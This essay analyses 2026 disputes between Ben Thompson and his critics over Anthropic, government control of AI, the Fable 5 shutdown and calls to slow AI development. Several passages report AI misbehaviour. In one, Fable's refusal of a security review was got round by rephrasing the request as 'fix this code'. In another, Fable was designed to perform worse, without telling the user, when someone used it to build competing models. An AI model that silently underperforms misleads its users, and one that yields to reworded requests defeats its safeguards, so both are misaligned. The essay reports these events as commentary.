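Thompson's wording supports both readings. He is making a prediction when he says that the government would be "incentivized to destroy" a private company with nuclear weapons, or that "the ones with guns aren't going to tolerate it". He never says that the government ought to destroy Anthropic, and he says he does not want it to. Wiblin reads a cynical phrase about who wins as a moral claim when he accuses Thompson of literally arguing that overwhelming might can make an action right.

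But Thompson does give advice in the Stratechery essay, which he ends by saying that Anthropic "needs to align itself with that reality". He also says that he personally does not want a San Francisco executive deciding how the country uses autonomous weapons, and that cheering for one to decide on surveillance leads to a more despotic future. These are judgements about who should hold power. He is most confusing when he writes that it "simply isn't tolerable for the U.S." to allow an independent power structure of this kind, because he does not say whether he is reporting the government's attitude or shares it. The one-line summary of the essay on Stratechery's index page *Department of Defense/War* is less careful, and describes Anthropic's concerns as legitimate but its position as "intolerable and misaligned with reality".

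So Thompson predicts retaliation and recommends submission, but he does not recommend the retaliation. A reader could easily miss this, because he directs nearly all his criticism in the essay at the company under attack.

### Thompson's clarifications

Thompson tried to correct this almost at once. On 2 March, in the technology talk show TBPN's *FULL INTERVIEW* (2026), he said that "this was not a normative article" and that he regretted leaving that caveat out. By "intolerable" he had meant intolerable to those with power, and he repeatedly said he was not endorsing what they did. He thought the designation was probably too broad, but believed its purpose was to hurt Anthropic and so prevent a company that would not be subservient from building a power base. He also regretted putting "this all on anthropic", which had left him open to the criticism that he was defending the White House.

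Thompson said he had wanted safety-minded people to hear that they fail "to grapple with a world of guns". He made an exception for Eliezer Yudkowsky, a safety writer who had raised the possibility of bombing data centres to stop dangerous AI. Thompson thought this was at least honest about what taking the danger seriously could involve. He wanted Anthropic to sell to the government and Congress to pass a law on digital surveillance. When told that such a law was unrealistic, he was open to the point, but answered that if legality is not the standard, a private executive ends up deciding. This is a difficulty for Anthropic's defenders, but also for Thompson, because until Congress acts, his standard permits the surveillance he says he fears.

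He followed this with a Stratechery update on 3 March. As summarised in RDCO's *Technological Scale and Government Control, Paramount/Netflix/Warner Bros* (2026), he again said his purpose was analytical, and he contrasted AI with nuclear weapons. The government paid for the bomb from the start, whereas private companies developed AI for civilian markets, so the government is only one customer among many. He expected it to demand control of such a powerful technology anyway, and to use coercion if its spending didn't give it enough influence.

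These clarifications answer the accusation that Thompson approved of the designation, but not Wiblin's test of the government's motive, which came three weeks later. They tend to strengthen the prediction Wiblin largely accepted anyway.

### Mowshowitz cancels his subscription

Mowshowitz replied to both the essay and the update in his weekly survey that same week. He admitted that on a close reading Thompson's argument is "technically" not normative, but said that he and almost everyone replying to Thompson on Twitter had read it as normative. He was angriest at Thompson's description of a negotiating position as an "unaccountable Amodei" unilaterally restricting the military. In a paragraph with more than a dozen obscenities, he said that a company may set terms for the use of its own property, and that a government that dislikes them can refuse to sign or cancel the contract. He said that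 without that right there is no private property and no republic.

Thompson had questioned this foundation on TBPN a few days earlier. He said that all rights depend on people agreeing to respect them and, in the end, on who can use violence successfully, and he doubted that today's property rights would survive very powerful AI. Mowshowitz replies that a government acting on that view, by destroying anyone who gathers enough resources to threaten it, would be a gangster state such as Russia, and that such states do not prosper. This is a good reason for Americans to resist the behaviour Thompson predicts, but it does not make the behaviour less likely.

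Mowshowitz found better evidence against the prediction in an interview Thompson published that week with Gregory Allen, the policy analyst whose remarks he had used in 2023. According to Mowshowitz, Allen stressed that the government needs legal authority to use force, and that Congress can give a company orders that the Pentagon usually cannot. Mowshowitz also highlights Elon Musk, who made a strategic decision during a war as a private citizen. The government eventually bought Musk's services under contract rather than seizing them. So a state can tolerate at least some private power over military operations, although a satellite service is much less of a rival than the AI Thompson has in mind.

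Mowshowitz nevertheless accepts much of Thompson's view of power. He writes that in a real emergency the Pentagon would be in charge whatever the contract said, and that "short of superintelligence, they're right" to think so. He sees this as a reason for the Pentagon to accept Anthropic's two limits and wait, while Thompson starts from the same imbalance of power and advises Anthropic to give way.

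Mowshowitz also doubts that force would get the government what it wanted. He agrees with a point in John Allard's essay on what would happen if the state tried to compel a leading AI company: officials could end up controlling a company that had fallen behind. This problem is easy to miss in Thompson's comparison with nuclear weapons, because a captured bomb still works, whereas an AI company keeps its lead only while its researchers stay and investors keep paying for computing power.

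Mowshowitz judged from the interview with Allen that Thompson understood how harmful the designation would be and sympathised with Anthropic in many ways, but was "unwilling to stand with the Republic". He turned off the automatic renewal of his Stratechery subscription and said he would stop using Thompson as a source when it expired, unless Thompson explicitly took the argument back.

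## Whether to slow AI down: Thompson and his critics from May 2026

Two months after the Pentagon dispute, the Trump administration began planning the kind of control over AI that Thompson had accused Biden of imposing. The cause was Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had announced in April and given only to selected organisations because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. By early May, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, officials were discussing a formal review of new models before release. The White House was also opposing Anthropic's plan to let 120 companies use Mythos instead of about 50.

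This was a sharp reversal. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance had suggested that AI companies asking for regulation might want to crush future competitors. David Sacks, until recently Trump's AI adviser, had accused safety advocates of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy". Thompson had said much the same in 2023, and at least one of his readers wondered whether he would now make that argument against a Republican president.

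### The planned reviews

Birchtree's *The Trump admin suddenly wants to regulate AI models* takes two passages from Thompson's 2023 essay, cuts out Biden's name, and presents them as Thompson's response to the news before revealing their source. In them, Thompson complains that the administration assumes AI is dangerous and arrogantly claims a role in an invention few of its members understand. The blogger has no great objection to either president's plan, but suspects that Thompson criticises Democrats loudly and keeps quiet about Trump.

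Thompson's one-line summaries of his AI pieces from 21 May to 10 June cover Nvidia, SpaceX, Apple, Microsoft and Anthropic's newest model, but do not mention the reviews. During those weeks, Trump backed away from the draft order after lobbying by Sacks and others, Fortune reported in *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026). On 2 June Trump signed the milder order that disclaims any mandatory licensing. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights saw this as the end of weeks of talk in Washington about an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves medicines.

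Mowshowitz also had to defend his consistency, since in 2023 he had hoped for something close to an approval system. In a May post, he described the plan as "a complete about-face" towards a regime where developers would need permission to release a highly capable model. One reader objected that he had been advocating a much more severe regime on his blog all along. Another answered that he had mostly asked for transparency, and for laws instead of executive orders. Both readers have a point, because Mowshowitz's immediate requests were modest, but he had said openly that he expected governments to forbid some models eventually.

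### The Fable shutdown

In the second week of June, Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with added safeguards. On the evening of Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department put Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls. As Mowshowitz explained in *American Government Takes Down Claude Fable* (2026), the controls barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including those in the United States and those on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic could not check its customers' citizenship, so it switched both models off for everyone.

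The government's letter gave no details of its concern. Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had reported a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Katie Moussouris, the only outside expert known to have seen Amazon's report, described the test in an account quoted by Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI. Researchers gave the models open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. When they asked for a security review, Fable refused. They then asked it to "fix this code" and, after several manual steps, turned the results into scripts that tested the repairs. Willison agreed with Moussouris that it was absurd to treat this as dangerous, because coding models are meant to fix bugs.

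Mowshowitz wrote in *The Once And Future Fable #2* (2026) that the shutdown was deeply stupid. But he argued in *The Once And Future Fable #3* that the White House must be able to take a model like Fable offline if it has a good reason, and that officials deserve some deference when they claim an emergency. He thought Anthropic should have taken Fable down, and that the government's claims then had to survive inspection, which they did not.

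Thompson reached a similar view of the facts. On 17 June he summarised his position as "The administration is very likely wrong about Fable", but added that this was "ultimately Anthropic's responsibility". Two days earlier he had said that he had little to add about a conflict with so many disputed facts, and that his March essay had already explained why the conflict was inevitable. He wrote that if Mythos was not powerful enough to justify drastic action, the next model or the one after it would be.

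Birchtree's suspicion was partly right. Thompson did say that Trump's officials were wrong, as he had in March about Hegseth's ban. But in 2023 he had written a whole essay against an order for companies to submit reports, and when a government turned off a model, he mostly criticized the company that made it.

The government restored access to Mythos for more than 100 American institutions on 26 June in a letter that did not mention Fable, according to Daring Fireball's *White House Grants Access to Anthropic’s Mythos Model to 100+ U.S. Institutions* (2026). By then OpenAI was also limiting GPT-5.6 to a few American companies, apparently at the government's request. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that Trump's supposedly voluntary testing programme had become a licensing system in practice. In 2023 Thompson had mistaken a reporting rule for an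 approval system. Less than three years later, Trump had revoked that rule, but his administration had something like an approval system and had enforced it with export controls.

### From cynicism to sincerity

Thompson begins *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, his essay of 15 June, by conceding that he can "certainly buy the case" that Mythos is better at finding and exploiting security flaws, and that Anthropic was right to release it cautiously. This does not commit him to regulation, since Anthropic acted voluntarily. But it weakens the 2023 advice to leave the editing until after the invention, because Thompson accepted a judgement of danger that Anthropic had made before the public had the model.

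He then asks why a company that thinks its model is so dangerous would release any version of it, and fight a government "doing exactly what you claim to want". (Days before the shutdown, Amodei had compared political institutions to a talking tree that takes a whole day to say hello, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*.) Thompson's explanation is that Anthropic needs three things.

Anthropic needs customers who use its products directly, because rivals copy new models quickly and a company selling only the model may never recover its costs. It also needs data on how people use Claude. With Fable, it began keeping all usage data for 30 days, even for business customers whose data it had promised not to keep. Anthropic said this was for safety and that it would not train on the data, but Thompson expects that it eventually will.

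His third item is power, where his evidence is best. Anthropic announced that Fable would perform worse, without telling the user, when someone used it to develop a competing frontier model. The company estimated that this would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, and said it was worried about speeding up developers with weaker safeguards. After complaints, it changed the policy so that Fable would openly pass such requests to an older model. Thompson points out that Anthropic had shown it could and would silently alter a product to suit its policy preferences, which is close to what the Pentagon had feared.

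In 2023, Thompson accused companies of exaggerating the danger of AI to obtain rules that would hold back their rivals. To prove it, he would have needed to show that the companies were insincere or that they had written the rules. In 2026, he thinks Anthropic believes everything it says. In his view, its staff are convinced that they alone take the danger seriously enough, and they use this to justify whatever they decide to do, including things that help the business. He compares the company to Apple, which has always presented self-serving decisions as good for its users, "and often they were". He respects this in Anthropic but also fears it, because nobody has to buy a phone, whereas superintelligence could rival the power of states.

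This account of Anthropic is more plausible than the old one, and it avoids the main objection to the 2023 essay, that many of the people warning about extinction had nothing to gain. But evidence that would have counted against the old charge, such as Anthropic making a sacrifice for safety, now supports the new one by showing how sincerely the company believes. Profits support it too, by showing what that belief allows the company to do.

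Thompson does make one falsifiable claim, that every policy change to come out of Anthropic's beliefs "happens to be great for business". *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5 export*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that Anthropic had hurt itself financially with unusually strict limits on Fable, which customers complained about endlessly, and had invited government scrutiny by warning so loudly about Mythos. It had also lost a contract by refusing the Pentagon's terms. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says that Anthropic only sometimes does the right thing when that hurts the company.

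Thompson also concludes that Anthropic's leaders effectively want "power over everything and everyone". The policy on competing models does not show that, because a company can refuse to help its rivals build something, and may think they should not build it, without stopping them.

### Survival and freedom

By September, people at several AI companies were calling for a slower pace. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, who believed that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He hoped for voluntary slowdowns until the labs shared a standard of safety. In "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September, Amodei warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to turn the entire internet into a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of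 damage.

Thompson responded in an update two days later. On his index page, he calls the proposal unrealistic and "mostly geared to political control of AI". Manton Reece (2026), a software developer, quoted the end of the update on his own blog. In that passage, Thompson writes that he finds the idea of national or global regulation of intelligence deeply off-putting and would "rather roll the dice and bet on humans figuring it out". He adds, "Surviving isn't everything; living freely counts for an awful lot as well."

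This is a disagreement about values, and Thompson deserves credit for stating it plainly. Plenty of people would accept some danger to avoid living under a government that rations intelligence. A week later he illustrated the point with New Hampshire's motto, "Live Free or Die". But the motto is about people risking their own lives, while anyone who builds a system that might kill everyone also risks the lives of people who would rather survive. Most people's answer would depend on whether the odds were one in a million or one in ten, and Thompson does not say what odds he would accept.

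Thompson's rejection of even a national regime is also hard to reconcile with his prediction in March that no government would tolerate a private company with power to rival its army. If that prediction is right, governments will control advanced AI whether or not he finds it off-putting, and he would have to say what kind of control he prefers.

Reece was not sure he agreed with all the implications, but said the update was making him think about his own view. After Thompson's September pieces, no safety writer seems to have answered him by name as Wiblin did in March. Mowshowitz had addressed the underlying argument shortly before, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*. He admits there that slowing AI means giving some group of people a way to steer part of the world's future, and that "there are reasons to worry about that". But he considers it necessary for survival, so he wants people to work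 out the best way to do it.

In December, Mowshowitz challenged the idea that going fast keeps people free. In *Being Against Handoverism* (2026), he discusses plans that end with AI systems in charge. The only alternative he knows of that isn't at least as bad as these plans is "to not build superintelligent AIs in the first place". If he is right, Thompson's wager could put freedom at risk as well as survival, because people who had handed their decisions to machines would not be living freely. As with open models, the disagreement depends on whether AI remains a tool.

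### Whether the fear depends on future people

In *Frontier Overhangs*, published on 21 September, Thompson (2026) traces the calls for a slowdown to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has had close ties to Anthropic. He says it is hard to reason with a philosophy that gives equal moral weight to every being who may ever exist, because this favours safety so heavily that "innovation is impossible and freedom is intolerable". He adds that the philosophy draws on the psychology of religion, in which questioning the premise is heresy, and supposes that this makes him a heretic.

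Some effective altruists do reason this way, but people can fear extinction without doing so. About eight billion people are alive today, so a 1 percent chance of killing them all amounts to an expected loss of 80 million lives, without counting anyone unborn.

A person who cares only about the living must also count the harm of delay, because slower AI could mean later cures. But even if a one-year delay led to ten million deaths that AI would have prevented, it would be worthwhile as long as it lowered the chance of extinction by more than an eighth of a percentage point. Counting future people changes the answer mainly when the risk is tiny or the delay is very long. Giving them the same weight as the living could justify waiting decades for a tiny reduction in risk, and Thompson has good reason to resist that. But Mowshowitz put the risk at about 70 percent, so his argument does not depend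 on counting future people.

The two men disagree about the size of the risk. Thompson's answer is "doubt in our ability to foresee the future, combined with faith in humanity". Doubt about the future is reasonable, but it applies equally to the forecast that people will cope. His argument therefore has to rely on faith, which is awkward in a passage that compares the other side to a religion. Even if that comparison were fair, it would not settle the disagreement, since people can hold a true belief dogmatically.

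Thompson names Amodei in this passage but none of his own critics. He says he expanded on his philosophical objections in the two most recent episodes of Sharp Tech, the podcast he hosts with Andrew Sharp.

### How a slowdown could help the labs

Most of *Frontier Overhangs* is about business. Thompson believes that concern for safety motivates the proposal to slow down, but says a slowdown would also help the leading labs with several problems. He calls these problems "overhangs" and thinks they have built up because models are improving so rapidly.

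The first is the capability overhang. Thompson starts from the harness, the software around a model that lets it use tools and carry out long tasks. He argues that profits go to companies that combine parts that are hard to separate, and away from those that make parts customers can swap. In March he had concluded that models and harnesses were hard to separate, so Anthropic and OpenAI, which make both, would earn more than people expected. His main example was Microsoft, which had built a new product for businesses around an Anthropic harness.

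He has since become less sure. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told him the arrangement was temporary and Microsoft would use its own harness with models from several companies, including open ones. Thompson also built a harness himself, though he found it very difficult. If customers can switch models so easily, a lab may continue to make better models without keeping the profits from them. Slower progress would give the labs time to turn what their models can already do into products that customers will stay with.

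That is a real benefit, but Thompson's own essay in June suggests a drawback at least as large. He wrote that the labs' advantage is short-lived, because open models, mainly from China, soon copy whatever the labs release. A lab that slows down while others continue gives them time to catch up. Microsoft would also have more time to perfect its harness. Whether Anthropic would gain overall depends on who else has to slow down.

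Even if Anthropic clearly gained from the policy, that would not make the policy wrong. It would be a reason to trust Amodei's word less and look for evidence from people who do not profit. Opponents of a slowdown have interests too. Smith (2026), in *Roundup #88*, lists first the Trump administration, which is worried about economic growth, and then investors. Thompson treats the commercial benefit as a subject for a strategy newsletter and rejects the safety argument on other grounds, so he avoids the cruder mistake of dismissing the policy because Anthropic would gain.

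Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, shares his suspicion but draws the opposite conclusion. He agrees with Amodei that a commercial race is dangerous, but thinks a company's moral concerns and self-interest cannot be aligned. Karpf notes that Amodei was very worried, but not enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public. Amodei had compared the outside evaluators at Anthropic to bank regulators, and Karpf replies that bank regulators matter because the government can punish a bank. He sees a conflict of interest as a reason for the state to make the rules.

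A company's gain matters most for the details of a policy, and in September the details were vague. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows what pacing means, so opponents attack things its supporters do not want. Amodei was more specific in a second essay, which Mowshowitz reviewed on 2 December. He asks for laws on pacing, risk assessment, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm even when they obey these laws, which would be an odd request from a company that only wanted protection. Mowshowitz strongly agrees about liability, but considers even Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate". None of Thompson's AI headlines from 16 November to 3 December is about slowing AI down.

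### Andrew Sharp and the evidence on hacking

*Some of All Fears* (Sharp, 2026) deals more directly with particular dangers. Sharp begins with a listener who had scolded him by email for not speaking up for ordinary people terrified by AI. He also rejects a podcast host's trust in the warnings of AI developers, and he names neither person. He answers both that "some people are just crazy", and that the public should treat leading AI researchers as fringe activists who are "sometimes right but often wrong".

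His other arguments are better. Biological weapons are hard to make, launching nuclear weapons takes several people, and most large financial institutions keep backups disconnected from any network. He also notes that in 2019 Amodei and his colleagues at OpenAI thought GPT-2, a very weak model by today's standards, was too dangerous to release. These are good reasons to doubt particular stories about disaster, but they are less reassuring about a system that could look for weaknesses nobody had listed. Sharp's remark that AI may never have malicious designs does not help much either, because a system could do great harm while pursuing a goal somebody gave it.

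The evidence has changed most on hacking. In 2023 Thompson wrote that people could already carry out cyberattacks "trivially" using the Internet. Platformer reported that by May 2026 the National Security Agency was using Mythos to look for flaws in Microsoft products, and that the government thought the model's skill at developing attacks made it a national security risk.

Thompson's description was fair for the much weaker models he was writing about in 2023. But he used it to dismiss rules meant for future models. A web page that explains an attack is very different from a system that can find a flaw and work out how to exploit it. He had largely conceded this in June by accepting the caution over Mythos.

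So far the damage has been much smaller than the ability would suggest. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI #192* at the end of October that security testers and well-meaning hackers had done most of the important hacking, and that nothing had yet caused major harm. He called this "borrowed time". Thompson and Sharp could reasonably answer that people were figuring it out, as the two had predicted.

A month later, American security agencies and eight large technology companies urged a rapid move to new forms of encryption after advances in code-breaking. In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz (2026) argued that AI would keep gaining abilities nobody had considered, and that some of the consequences could be terrifying if American companies' closed models did not have a large lead. The next day, Sharp Tech discussed listeners' questions about cryptography and Anthropic.
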